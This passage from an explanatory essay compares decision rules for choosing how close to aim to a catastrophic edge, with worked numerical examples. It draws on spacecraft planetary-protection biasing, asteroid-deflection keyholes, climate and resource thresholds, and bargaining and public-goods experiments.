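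In the standard example, where the agent aims depends on what causes the errors. If they are purely random, an overshoot needs no more explanation than any other outcome, so the agent can't ignore it and aims at 7.25. If an error of more than 2.5 units would instead require a mechanical fault, and the agent may ignore faults, it aims at 7.5 and has a 0.6 percent chance of disaster.

Small abnormalities do not add up on this account, which is a serious weakness when it is applied to a complicated machine. Smith gives the example of a damaged roof that needs all 20 of its supports. If the failure of any one support is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the collapse of the roof. Yet if each support independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the roof has an 18 percent chance of collapsing. Smith suggests setting a more demanding threshold for such a case, admits that this looks ad hoc, and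 leaves the problem open. A rocket with thousands of well-tested parts raises much the same problem.

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three other objections from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson. The first is that an agent might choose an option that is never better than another and is worse in some ignored state. Smith breaks such ties by ordinary expected utility. The second is that the agent may ignore a risk that it could cheaply treat, such as early Lyme disease without symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence, so after a tick bite the agent could no longer ignore the disease.

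The third objection is that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks. Smith rejects this, arguing that a shopper can reasonably choose a route to the shops by distance and prices, even though one route might carry a slightly higher chance of hitting a diplomat's car and so setting off a nuclear war. That seems right for the shopper, but it is less reassuring for a launch team, whose work largely consists of thinking about faults that would need a special explanation.

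### Giving absolute priority to avoiding disaster

Some people think that no amount of ordinary benefit can make up for a disaster. Philosophers call this *lexical priority*. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, represents it by giving each outcome two utilities in a fixed order. In the standard example, disaster becomes (−1, 0) and a safe outcome y becomes (0, y). The agent compares options by their expected first utilities, which depend only on the chance of disaster, and uses the second utilities only to break ties.

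When errors have a maximum size w, this agent behaves like an expected-utility agent. It can make disaster impossible by aiming at 10 − w, and it calls off the attempt when w exceeds 7. With bell-curve errors it always calls off the attempt, as maximin does. Without that option it would have no best aim, because aiming lower would always reduce the danger a little more.

The two-place scheme still improves on giving disaster an infinite negative utility. Smith describes a doctor with three cures for a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If the patient's death has infinite disutility, all three cures are equally bad, whereas the two-place scheme correctly favours the third.

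To let such an agent act at all, Smith follows Chad Lee-Stronach in adding a threshold below which it may ignore the chance of disaster. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and σ = 1, an agent that uses this permission aims at about 6.91, the same place as under the chance constraint, because an absolute ban above a threshold and indifference below it together amount to a cap. When σ is small, an agent under the chance constraint keeps a wider margin because it still counts disasters within the cap, while an agent that ignores them aims as close as the threshold allows.

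### Screening against a safe option

The rules so far take the agent's probabilities for granted. Savochkin's *mistake aversion* is for an agent that has a best estimate of the probabilities but worries that it may be wrong. It works in two stages. The agent first considers each alternative probability distribution q that it finds plausible, and discards any option that fails the test

EU(option, under q) ≥ k(q) · EU(safe option, under q)

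where k(q) is a number between 0 and 1. It then maximises expected utility among the remaining options, using its best estimate. The safe option always passes, so the agent always has something to choose.

The worst outcome must have a utility of 0, so the standard example needs 100 added to each utility. This makes disaster 0, calling off 103 and a perfect result 110. (Outcomes originally below −100 are too improbable to matter and can also count as 0.) Suppose the agent's best estimate is σ = 1, but it thinks that σ might be 2. If k = 1, an aim must be at least as good as calling off even when σ is 2. The aim of 7.25 fails badly, because its expected utility is then −2.1 on the original scale, compared with 3 for calling off. The agent chooses the closest aim that passes, which is about 6.21. If k = 0.98, the aim can be about 2 units worse than calling off when σ is 2, so the agent chooses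 6.76.

This seems a sensible way to guard against overconfidence, and Savochkin notes that financial firms similarly maximise profit while limiting their losses in imagined crises. In Savochkin's model economy, when a risky asset is about as volatile as the American stock market, replacing one of the two investors with a mistake-averse one raises the asset's extra return from about 4 to about 7 percent. The effect vanishes when volatility is very low, because the safe and risky assets are then nearly equivalent.

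For k below 1, however, the test becomes more lenient as the disaster becomes worse, because the permitted loss is a fixed fraction of the difference in value between disaster and calling off. With k = 0.98, the permitted loss is about 2 units when disaster is worth −100, but about 20 units when disaster is worth −1,000. The agent can correct for this by raising k, and the problem disappears at k = 1. The choice of which alternative values of σ to consider matters more. An agent that considers σ = 3 possible and sets k = 1 will call off, because even the best aim at that σ is worth less than 3.

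The next table compares the rules with bell-curve errors. Mistake aversion has k = 1 and an alternative σ of twice the best estimate.

| Rule | Aim at σ = 1 | Chance of disaster | Expected utility | Calls off above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore risks below 1% | 7.67 | 1.00% | 6.57 | σ = 2.97 |
| Expected utility | 7.25 | 0.30% | 6.92 | σ = 2.54 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 7.02 | 0.14% | 6.86 | σ = 1.92 |
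| Chance capped at 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.10% | 6.80 | σ = 2.23 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 6.52 | 0.03% | 6.50 | σ = 1.29 |
| Mistake aversion | 6.21 | 0.01% | 6.20 | σ = 1.27 |
| Maximin, minimax regret, strict priority | none | 0% | 3 | always |

Among the rules that allow an attempt, the aims are within 1.5 units of each other, but the largest σ at which the agent will try varies by a factor of more than two. The choice of rule therefore matters most when a clumsy agent is deciding whether to try.

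### Trading disaster against small gains

Under expected utility, the best aim is 7.25. Compared with an aim of 6.91, it leads to about two more disasters in every 1,000 attempts and adds about a third of a unit to each success. Many people would object to this trade-off. Smith reports the view that nobody should risk a severe outcome for a minor benefit, whatever the odds.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) distinguishes two parts of the standard defence of maximising expected utility. The first is that, as independent choices accumulate, maximising expected utility becomes ever more likely to do better than any given alternative. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent that aims at 7.25 ends up about 120 units ahead on average, even after its two extra disasters. This argument has little force for a team that will launch once. The second is that anyone whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern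 axioms already chooses as if maximising expected utility. If two extra disasters seem too many, the figure of −100 does not represent how bad the agent thinks a disaster is.

The second defence seems to answer the objection for ordinary risks. Someone who refuses every such trade is led to the strict priority rule, and so would never launch, drive to a pharmacy or prescribe a medicine. People who make the objection mostly want disaster to count for more, and expected utility allows this by assigning disaster a lower utility.

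Cases with tiny probabilities are harder. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die.

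Anyone who accepts each swap but rejects the whole series must hold that every ticket is better than the one before it, yet that the last is no better than the first. Anyone who doesn't hold this must be either *reckless*, preferring the last ticket and its almost certain death to the first ticket's guaranteed year of life, or *timid*, at some point refusing a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.

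The same dilemma arises for disasters. Suppose an attempt yields 10 except for a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. An expected-utility agent calls it off if the disaster is worse than about −7 billion. This is the reckless side of the dilemma. An agent that ignores such small chances makes the attempt however bad the disaster would be. Risk-weighted utility does not help, because any fixed positive weight on a disaster decides the choice once the disaster is bad enough.

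Beckstead and Thomas repair the de minimis rule before they criticise it. Under their version, *tail discounting*, the agent ignores the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. Splitting outcomes no longer changes the answer, but the rule gives bizarre results near the threshold. Under the rule, a chance just below the threshold that 10^80 people will suffer for a year is no worse than a very slightly larger chance that one person will suffer for an hour.

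Smith's normic theory avoids that sharp probability cutoff but still faces the dilemma. If the devil's tickets depend on a fair lottery, no result is abnormal, so the agent can't ignore any of them and accepts all 50,000 swaps unless the value of extra years has an upper limit. Limiting value is also timid, and it looks worse when applied to disasters. An agent near the limit might accept a coin toss in which heads makes 10^80 people suffer instead of 10^10 and tails gives one person an extra enjoyable day.

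Tarsney uses *stochastic dominance* to look for a middle way between the two. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of utility, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. In the standard example with bell-curve errors, dominance alone rules out only aims beyond 10, because each aim up to 10 gives the best chance of reaching some level, and calling off gives the best chance of avoiding disaster.

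Tarsney shows that dominance becomes much stronger when the agent is very unsure about value that its choice does not affect, such as how well the rest of the world is going. With enough of this background uncertainty, an option with higher expected utility dominates its rivals. This happens much less readily when the option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of something enormous, so the agent must take ordinary good gambles but may decline the devil's last offers. The argument works for agents that care about the total value in the world. A team that cares only about its own satellite has no such background uncertainty, so under dominance it may still call off or aim anywhere up to the edge.

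## Aiming wide first and correcting later

In the cases so far, the agent aims once and has to accept any error, but many agents can correct their aim afterwards. A driver backing up to a wall can stop well short, look round and then creep closer. A wide margin makes sense while the error is large, and the agent can give up most of it after measuring its position.

### A second shot in the standard example

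Suppose the agent's errors have σ = 3. A single shot is not worth taking, because the best aim, 3.04, has an expected utility of 1.91, while calling off has a utility of 3.

Now suppose the agent can measure its position after the first shot and move to a new aim. The second error, including any measurement error, has σ = 0.5. With that accuracy, the best aim is 8.5, which has an expected utility of 8.35. Each unit of movement reduces utility by 0.2. Only the final position counts, so an agent that first overshoots the edge can still move back.

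The correction happens with probability p. Otherwise the first shot stands. The expected utility of a first aim a is then

EU(a) = p · [8.35 − 0.2 · D(a)] + (1 − p) · S(a)

where D(a) is the average distance the agent has to move and S(a) is the expected utility of a single shot at a with σ = 3.

| Chance that the correction happens | Best first aim | Chance of disaster | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
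| 100% | 8.50 | 0.14% | 7.87 |
| 97% | 5.67 | 0.36% | 7.37 |
| 90% | 4.34 | 0.42% | 6.83 |
| 50% | 3.26 | 0.68% | 4.59 |
| 0% | 3.04 | 1.0% | 1.91 |

The attempt is worth making if the correction has at least about a one in five chance of happening. If that chance is 97 percent, the agent could pay up to 4.37 in advance for the equipment and still do better than by calling the attempt off.

If the correction is certain to work, the agent should first aim straight at 8.5 to keep the later move short. Even a 3 percent chance that the correction fails moves the best first aim back by almost three units, because an uncorrected shot aimed at 8.5 passes the edge 31 percent of the time. If moving carried no penalty, the first aim would matter only when the correction failed. The agent would then start at 3.04, the best aim without a second chance, however unlikely failure was.

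### Aiming a spacecraft to miss

Spacecraft navigators face a very similar problem. A craft that flies past a planet, or the rocket stage that follows it, may carry microbes from Earth, and a crash could contaminate the planet. Navigators therefore deliberately aim to one side at first and remove the offset with a later manoeuvre, a practice called *aim-point biasing*. If the craft fails before the manoeuvre, it misses the planet. The manoeuvre uses fuel, and navigators express the amount as the change in velocity required.

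In *Flight Path and Mission Strategies to Satisfy Outer Planet Quarantine Constraints*, Gonzalez and Stavro (1971) calculated what aiming wide first and correcting later would require for a mission to Jupiter, Saturn and Pluto launching in 1977. They allowed a 7.1 in 100,000 chance of contaminating each planet and assumed that any impact by a large object would contaminate it.

The first bias is at *injection*, the final rocket burn that sends the craft towards Jupiter. Removing it 20 days after launch takes a velocity change of about 20 metres per second. The two later manoeuvres before Jupiter that affect the impact risk there can aim directly at the desired point, because the remaining errors are by then too small to threaten an impact.

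The exact figure depends on what the navigators try to optimise. It is 18.5 metres per second if they choose the biased aim that keeps the next correction small, about 20 if they choose the one that keeps the average squared miss small, and 57 if they maximise the chance that the craft is already on target after the first correction. Moving some of the permitted risk from the later manoeuvres to injection only lowers the 18.5 to 18.3.

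The second bias, at Jupiter, is meant to protect Saturn. Jupiter's gravity bends the craft's path and magnifies any error in it. In the calculation, a 6-arc-second pointing error in the guidance instrument five days before the craft reaches Jupiter produces a 300 km miss there. At Saturn this becomes an error ellipse of about 325,000 by 304,000 km.

Gonzalez and Stavro used this ellipse to find the chance of hitting Saturn from each possible aim point, and drew contours through the points where the chance was 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The aim point they wanted for the mission had a 2.7 percent chance of impact. They put the probability of carrying out the next manoeuvre at 0.97, so the chance of failing to carry it out and then hitting Saturn would be about 0.03 · 0.027, or 8 in 10,000. That is about twenty times the 4 in 100,000 they allowed for aiming errors. For an aim point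 on the 1 in 1,000 contour, the chance is 3 in 100,000, which is within the limit.

Many points lie on that contour, and the one that needs the smallest shift in aim at Jupiter takes the least correction later. To find it, Gonzalez and Stavro drew a circle of aim points around the desired point at Jupiter, which becomes an ellipse at Saturn, and enlarged the circle until the ellipse just touched the contour, at 485 km. Removing this bias after Jupiter takes 10 to 11 metres per second. Pluto needs no bias, because the chance of hitting it is already low enough.

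The slides *Planetary Protection*, held by the National Academies, give the general formula. They split a flight into segments between manoeuvres. The chance that a segment ends in an impact is the product of three probabilities: that no earlier segment ended in one, that this segment is on an impact path, and that the craft stays on that path. Aiming wide, or biasing, reduces the second probability and reliable engines reduce the third, so a mission with reliable engines can aim closer.

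### Current limits

These limits are chance constraints, or caps on the probability of disaster. NASA's 2022 technical standard requires a rocket stage leaving Earth orbit, or a cruise stage, to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Mars within 50 years of launch. A craft that flies past or orbits Mars gets much looser caps of 1 percent for the first 20 years and 5 percent for the next 30, presumably because it has to go close to do its job.

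A mission can also meet the standard by launching with fewer than 500,000 bacterial spores, whatever its chance of impact. Cleaning the craft reduces the harm an impact could do, not the chance of one. For Europa, Enceladus and similar icy worlds, the cap applies to contamination rather than impact. The chance that a passing craft introduces a living organism into a potentially habitable body of water must stay below 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 years.

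Showing that a mission meets such a cap can be hard. In *A Massively Parallel Bayesian Approach to Planetary Protection Trajectory Analysis and Design* (2015), Wallace says that checking the limit for rocket stages by brute-force simulation would take a decade of computer time. Wallace reduces this time by using the stage's known reliability and spreading the remaining simulations over many computers.

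NASA is revising its approach to planetary protection. Cowing (2026) published a directive from the head of the agency on 29 September 2026, in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. Blizovsky (2026) explains in *לקראת משימות מאוישות* ("Towards crewed missions") that the directive calls for models of the risk instead of detailed rules about microbes on spacecraft. The starting point is a contamination probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per mission, and missions that search for life keep the existing requirements. Recommendations for carrying out the change are due by December 2026. Cowing (2026) reports in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* that an international panel endorsed its own update to the Mars policy, also on 29 September.

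### Approaching Earth in steps

The limits are stricter for a craft that returns from Mars, since it might bring back something harmful. The European Space Agency (ESA) designed the Earth Return Orbiter to carry Martian samples home in a capsule. The chance of releasing Martian particles into Earth's biosphere had to stay below one in a million for 100 years (Rocchi, Sanchez Perez and Affentranger, 2024, *Planetary Protection impact on the trajectory design of the MSR-ERO mission*). To be safe, the designers assumed that any collision between the orbiter and Earth would release Martian particles.

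The orbiter would therefore have approached Earth in steps. Its main engines would have left it on a path that missed Earth by 160,000 km, and three manoeuvres would then have brought it closer as its predicted path became more certain.

| Days before arrival | Miss distance before | Miss distance after | Change in velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 160,000 km | 40,000 km | 11.8 m/s |
| 60 | 40,000 km | 5,000 km | 7.6 m/s |
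| 30 | 5,000 km | 1,600 km | 2.2 m/s |

A later correction can use better information, but it requires a larger change in velocity. Ninety days before the spacecraft reaches Earth, a change of one metre per second brings its path about 10,000 km closer to the planet, while at 30 days the same change brings it only about 1,500 km closer. The designers spread the approach over three manoeuvres, which kept the extra velocity change below 30 metres per second.

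The steps could not remove the danger completely. To deliver the capsule accurately, the orbiter had to put itself on a collision course with Earth, release the capsule, and steer away about four days after taking that course. If it failed to steer away, it would certainly hit Earth. No choice of aim could help at that stage, so the designers relied on backup systems that would keep the orbiter's critical functions working after any two faults. If the orbiter became unable to tolerate another fault earlier in the approach, it was designed to wait a limited time for instructions and then steer away by itself while it still could.

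A craft steered away from Earth may also come back. Some paths past Earth put the craft into an orbit around the Sun that makes it meet Earth again years later. A narrow region that leads to such a collision is called a *keyhole*. In one simulation, the most fuel-efficient way of avoiding Earth sent the orbiter towards a keyhole with an impact about 11 years later. A slightly different aim required only 0.5 metres per second more change in velocity and cut the chance of impact by a factor of about 100.

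For the same reason, moving as far from Earth as possible is not always best. For an emergency between the second and third steps, Rocchi and colleagues found that going as far as the fuel allowed left a 1 in 1,000 chance of impact within the century. Aiming for a gap between the dangerous orbits reduced that chance to 3 in 100,000. This is still above one in a million, but the full calculation would also multiply it by the chance of such an emergency.

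After a normal flyby, the designers could do better by waiting and measuring. They could determine the new orbit's period to within 0.001 days from observations around the closest approach, then change it by about 0.8 days with a final manoeuvre. This is enough to move the orbiter out of a keyhole, which a manoeuvre made before the measurement would have done only by luck.

The orbiter is unlikely to fly. Aerospace America reported that the US budget for 2026 included no money for Mars Sample Return, the programme the orbiter belonged to. According to European Spaceflight's *ESA Member States Call for Cancellation of Earth Return Orbiter*, an ESA director said in March 2026 that the member states had asked ESA to cancel it. ESA has begun talks with Airbus, the builder, about reusing parts such as the electric engines.

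### Hitting an asteroid once

A mission to deflect an asteroid must also avoid keyholes, but it has much less opportunity to correct errors. The usual plan is to crash a spacecraft into the asteroid many years before it would hit Earth, so that a tiny change in speed adds up to a miss. NASA's DART mission showed in September 2022 that such an impact can change an asteroid's orbit. Navigators can adjust the spacecraft's path on the way, but they cannot undo the impact. If the impact pushes the asteroid into a keyhole, the asteroid will return, and a second mission may have far less time.

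Asteroids that could hit Earth often have more than one possible impact date. In *Keyhole-Based Site Selection for Kinetic Impact Deflection of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2025) found that this was true of 29 of the 36 asteroids above a certain level on a standard hazard scale. Earlier work had found more than 200 possible impacts between 2167 and 2200 for the asteroid Bennu.

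Mission designers can partly control the direction of the push by choosing where the spacecraft strikes the asteroid. Chesley and Farnocchia (2014), in *Guided asteroid deflection by kinetic impact*, explain that an impact throws out debris roughly at right angles to the surface, and the recoil adds to the push. Striking off-centre therefore turns the push to one side. The total push is weaker, but it may move the asteroid further from Earth. Each point on the surface corresponds to a change in the asteroid's orbit, so designers can map which strike points would send the asteroid into a keyhole.

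Nobody knows beforehand how much the debris will add to the spacecraft's push. The total push may about equal the spacecraft's own momentum if the asteroid is porous, or be five to ten times as large if it is rocky. Chesley and Farnocchia suggest averaging over the plausible values and striking where the resulting chance of an Earth impact is lowest. They also mention sending a scout first to learn more about the asteroid. Reducing the error in advance can be worthwhile when the agent can't correct it later.

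Makadia and colleagues turn this into a method for choosing the impact site. They simulate hundreds of millions of impacts, using DART's results on the recoil, and for each one calculate the chance that the asteroid passes through a keyhole and later hits Earth. They then map these chances across the asteroid's surface, blur the map to allow for the spacecraft's aiming error, and repeat the process for different moments in the asteroid's rotation. The best site is the point on the blurred map with the lowest chance of a later Earth impact.

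Blurring the map has the same effect as averaging utility over the bell curve in the standard example. A tiny safe spot surrounded by keyholes may look perfect on the original map but poor on the blurred one. For Bennu, Makadia and colleagues assumed a targeting uncertainty of 25 metres and excluded a border around the asteroid's visible face, where the spacecraft might miss the asteroid.

That exclusion is stricter than maximizing expected utility requires. A site near the border might be worth a one-in-a-million chance of missing if it made a later Earth impact much less likely. But missing wastes the whole mission, and if there are good sites further in, excluding the border probably gives up little expected utility.

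### When the correction fails or comes too late

Multiplying the chance of a bad first shot by the average chance of a failed correction gives the chance of both only if the two are independent, and often they aren't. A fault that throws a spacecraft off course may also disable the engine it needs to get back. In the two-stage example, suppose the agent aims first at 5.67 and the correction still fails 3 percent of the time overall, but always after an overshoot. The expected utility then falls from 7.37 to about 4.4. Making the attempt is still better than calling it off, but an agent that assumed independence would greatly overestimate its value.

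A correction may also come too late to undo the damage from the first error. A satellite team can adjust an orbit after launch, but only if the rocket didn't explode on the way up. Suppose that passing the edge on the first shot is final, while an agent that lands short can still move closer with 97 percent probability. The best first aim then drops to about 1.3, far below the 3.04 of an agent with no second chance, because the agent will probably be able to move closer later. The attempt is worth about 6.5.

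## When the agent does not know where the edge is

A spacecraft navigator knows where Mars is and is unsure only about where the craft will go. In many other problems, the agent is also unsure where the edge is. For example, a fishing fleet may not know how small a fish stock can get before it collapses.

Suppose the agent in the standard example has σ = 2 and believes that the edge follows a bell curve centred on 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A disaster happens when the outcome exceeds the edge, so its probability depends on the difference between the two. If the error and the edge are independent, the standard deviation of this difference is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5.

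| Edge | Aim | Chance of disaster | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known to be at 10 | 5.02 | 0.64% | 4.31 |
| Uncertain, and the agent allows for it | 4.03 | 0.84% | 3.11 |
| Uncertain, but the agent assumes 10 | 5.02 | 2.3% | 2.50 |

Uncertainty about the edge moves the best aim back by about one unit and makes the attempt worth barely more than calling it off. If the standard deviation of the edge's position were above about 1.58, the agent should call off the attempt. An agent that ignores the uncertainty aims at 5.02 and does worse, on average, than if it had called off the attempt.

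For a single attempt, uncertainty about the edge acts almost exactly like extra execution error. An agent with σ = 2.5 and a known edge would aim at 4.01. Practice reduces execution error but not uncertainty about the edge, so even an agent that always hit its aim exactly would aim at only about 6.1, where the attempt is worth 5.6. A survey that revealed the edge beforehand would raise the expected utility of the agent with σ = 2 from 3.11 to about 4.47, partly because the agent could then call off the attempt if the edge was below about 8.7.

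Aiming error and uncertainty about the edge also differ when the agent tries repeatedly, because the error changes with each attempt while the edge stays where it is. An agent that keeps aiming at 4.03 crosses the edge about once in 700 attempts if the edge is at 10, but about once in 15 if it is at 7.

### What safe attempts teach

A safe outcome rules out every edge below it. If the agent aims at 4.03 and lands there, it rules out only edges it already considered almost impossible. Even after 100 safe attempts at that aim, the highest outcome would typically be about 9, which rules out only the lowest quarter of the possible edges.

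A lucky overshoot is more informative. If an attempt lands safely at 10, it rules out half the possible edges. The best next aim rises from 4.03 to about 5.9, and its expected utility from 3.11 to about 5.1. But going past 10 now looks more dangerous than before. The agent originally gave a 13 percent chance to an edge between 10 and 10.5, and this doubles to 26 percent because only half the original possibilities remain.

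In *Threatening thresholds?*, Diekert (2017) calls this kind of learning "affirmative". It confirms that a position is safe without showing how near the edge is. If the agent thought an edge at 11 twice as likely as one at 12, it still does after landing safely at 10. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon. People who have blown up many balloons know roughly what size is safe, but they can't tell when the one in their hands will burst.

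The agent can find the edge by trial and error only by crossing it. Even then, it learns only that the edge lies between its highest safe outcome and the one that caused the disaster. If the disaster is irreversible, this knowledge comes too late, so the agent needs another source of information about the edge, such as a survey or other cases of the same kind.

### When to stop advancing

Economists have studied unknown thresholds mainly for natural resources and the climate. *Optimal Regulation of Natural Resources in the Presence of Irreversible Threshold Effects* (Nævdal, 2003) sets out conditions for the best policy both when the threshold's location is known and when it isn't. In these models, the agent controls its position well and keeps whatever it gains by advancing, so a small step can be worth a real risk of crossing the threshold.

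Suppose an agent can hold any position exactly and earns y units a year at position y. A permanent income of one unit a year is worth 20 units today. Crossing the edge ends the income and is worth −100. The agent knows that 5 is safe and thinks the edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 20.

From a safe position s, a small step h gains 20h. It crosses the edge with probability h/(20 − s), and crossing loses 20s + 100. The agent should advance until the gain equals the expected loss:

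20 = (20s + 100) / (20 − s)

This gives s = 7.5. Moving from 5 to 7.5 carries a 17 percent chance of disaster but raises expected utility from 100 to about 108. If disaster were worth −200 instead, the agent should stay at 5.

Now suppose a reckless predecessor had already reached 9 safely. Going further isn't worth the risk, but there is no reason to retreat, since 9 is known to be safe. So two agents with the same values and the same initial beliefs about the edge may rightly stay at different positions because of what happened before. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, credit this result to Tsur and Zemel (1994) and prove it under weaker assumptions.

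An agent that moves from 5 to 7.5 runs the same risk of crossing the edge however many steps it takes, and small steps only delay the income. Diekert proves that the agent should therefore experiment once or never. Small steps do make sense if going further past the edge does more damage, or if the agent cannot move all at once.

In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), crossing an unknown temperature threshold permanently changes how the climate responds to emissions. In the model, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C of warming. A rise from 1 to 1.1°C would therefore have a 3.1 percent chance of crossing it, and a rise from 3 to 3.1°C a 7.9 percent chance.

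In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the best carbon tax for 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide without a threshold and up to $14 with one. Adding the threshold lowers peak warming under the best policy from 3.3°C to as little as 2.8°C. When they remove the delay between emissions and warming, the best policy holds the temperature for most of a century at the highest level known to be safe. It doesn't do this when the delay is included, because today's emissions then give only weak control over next year's temperature.

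### Crossings that nobody notices

In these models, the agent would know at once if it had crossed the edge. Liski and Salanié give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the point where catastrophic melting becomes inevitable. When a crossing can go unnoticed, the absence of catastrophe so far does not prove that the present position is safe.

They call the probability that a past step has already triggered a disaster the *legacy* of the past. Suppose a step had a 20 percent chance of crossing the edge, and the disaster follows a crossing after a random delay that averages ten years. In their model, the delay is equally likely to end in any year, however long it has already lasted. After ten years without a disaster, the legacy is

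0.2 · e⁻¹ / (0.8 + 0.2 · e⁻¹) = 8.4 percent

After 30 years it is 1.2 percent. The agent now learns something about the edge by waiting, which it did not do when crossings were obvious.

The effect of a high legacy depends on whether retreating would limit the damage. If retreating would do little, the agent should advance further than it otherwise would and enjoy the gains while they last. If it would help a lot, the agent should retreat first and perhaps advance again once enough time has passed. Liski and Salanié compare the agent to a skater on thin ice who hears a crack and can still turn back towards the shore.

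Guillouet and Martimort (*Acting in the Darkness*, 2026) find a similar fatalism in a model where crossing the edge raises the chance of a catastrophe from then on. As the agent approaches the furthest point where the edge could be, it becomes almost sure that it has already crossed, so it has little left to protect and acts more boldly.

### No single probability distribution

An agent may have too little evidence to settle on one distribution for the edge. Suppose that in the standard example with σ = 2, it cannot tell whether the bell curve for the edge should be centred on 9, 10 or 11. The best attempt is worth 2.1 if the centre is 9, 3.1 if it is 10 and 4.1 if it is 11, while calling off is worth 3.

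If the agent judges each aim by the least favourable distribution, it calls off the attempt. If it prefers one option to another only when all the distributions agree, it has no preference between aiming at 4.03, which is worth between 1.5 and 3.7, and calling off the attempt. If it gives the three distributions equal weight, they combine into a single distribution, and it can maximise expected utility.

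Judging by the least favourable distribution has the same weakness as maximin, because the result depends on which distributions the agent is willing to consider. A distribution centred on 9.9 would still justify an attempt, but one centred on 9.8 would not. It's hard to see what evidence could help an agent decide between those two centres if it cannot decide between 9 and 11.

Lemoine and Traeger use a milder rule, in which the policymaker dislikes risks with poorly known probabilities more than risks with well-known ones. In their climate model, even an extreme dislike raises the best carbon tax for 2015 by only 6 percent, a much smaller increase than the threshold itself causes. They also show that this dislike can reduce caution when the risk is large, because the policymaker may prefer to save resources for after the disaster instead of spending them on a slightly better chance of avoiding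 it.

### When the other side's claim sets the edge

In the salary example, the worker faced an unknown threshold that the firm had already fixed. In a game that John Nash analysed in 1953, each player's choice determines where the other's edge is. Two players simultaneously name how much of 10 units they each want. Both get what they claimed if the claims total 10 or less, but both get nothing if the total is even slightly higher.

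A player who expects the other to claim 4 should claim exactly 6. Any pair of claims that adds up to 10, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own claim. The players cannot tell from the game which pair to expect, and if each aims for one that favors them, their claims add up to more than 10 and both get nothing.

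Nash's solution was to blur the edge. Suppose the players aren't quite sure how much there is to divide, so the chance that their claims are compatible falls smoothly as the total rises. Call this chance h(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the claims. Each player i chooses a claim to maximise uᵢ(xᵢ) · h(x₁ + x₂), where uᵢ is the utility of getting the claim and getting nothing is worth 0. In an equilibrium where agreement is possible, this gives

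u₁′/u₁ = −h′/h = u₂′/u₂

where the dash marks the rate of change. A slightly higher claim adds the same risk whoever makes it, so each player's utility must rise by the same proportion in return.

Claims of 9 and 1 fail this test if utility equals the amount received. Asking for 0.1 more would raise the smaller claim by 10 percent and the larger by about 1 percent, so the player with the smaller claim has much more reason to ask for more. These incentives balance only when the claims are equal. If the amount to divide follows a bell curve around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, each player claims about 4.4 and the claims succeed 88 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, each claims 4.88 and the claims succeed 99 percent of the time. As the uncertainty disappears, the claims approach 5 each.

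In general, the claims approach the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximizes the product u₁ · u₂. If the second player is risk-averse, with utility √x₂, that division is 6.67 to 3.33, so the more cautious player gets less.

The selection depends on how the edge is blurred. If the amount is equally likely to be anything from 9 to 11, the chance of success has a sharp corner at 9, and any division of 9 that gives each player at least 2 is an equilibrium. In theory, a little uncertainty helps the players only if they work out its consequences. Diekert reports that when Bochet and colleagues (2013) ran a version of the game with an uncertain amount, participants failed to coordinate on the cautious equilibrium even though it was better for everyone. It is unclear whether they could talk to each other first.

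### Groups facing a catastrophic threshold

When several players face the same threshold, one player's restraint protects all of them. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if countries know where a catastrophic threshold is, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to stay clear of it, because a country that did too little would bring the catastrophe on itself as well.

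Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

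When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one person gave far less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and half of them were also unsure of the loss. Sixteen contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance. Groups contributed an average of 77 chips when only the threshold was uncertain, compared with 151 when everything was known. The students still proposed targets averaging 166 chips, but 82 percent gave less than they had pledged.

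The payoffs explain this. If the threshold is 150 and the others give 135 chips, the last member can save €15 by giving 15 chips, which cost €6. When the threshold is uncertain, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the contributor, who also gets €0.05 back from the chip. The whole group gains €2, so it does best to contribute 200 chips, although each member does best to contribute nothing. The group's best total rises from 150 to 200, just as a single agent leaves a wider margin when the edge is uncertain, but actual contributions fall by half.

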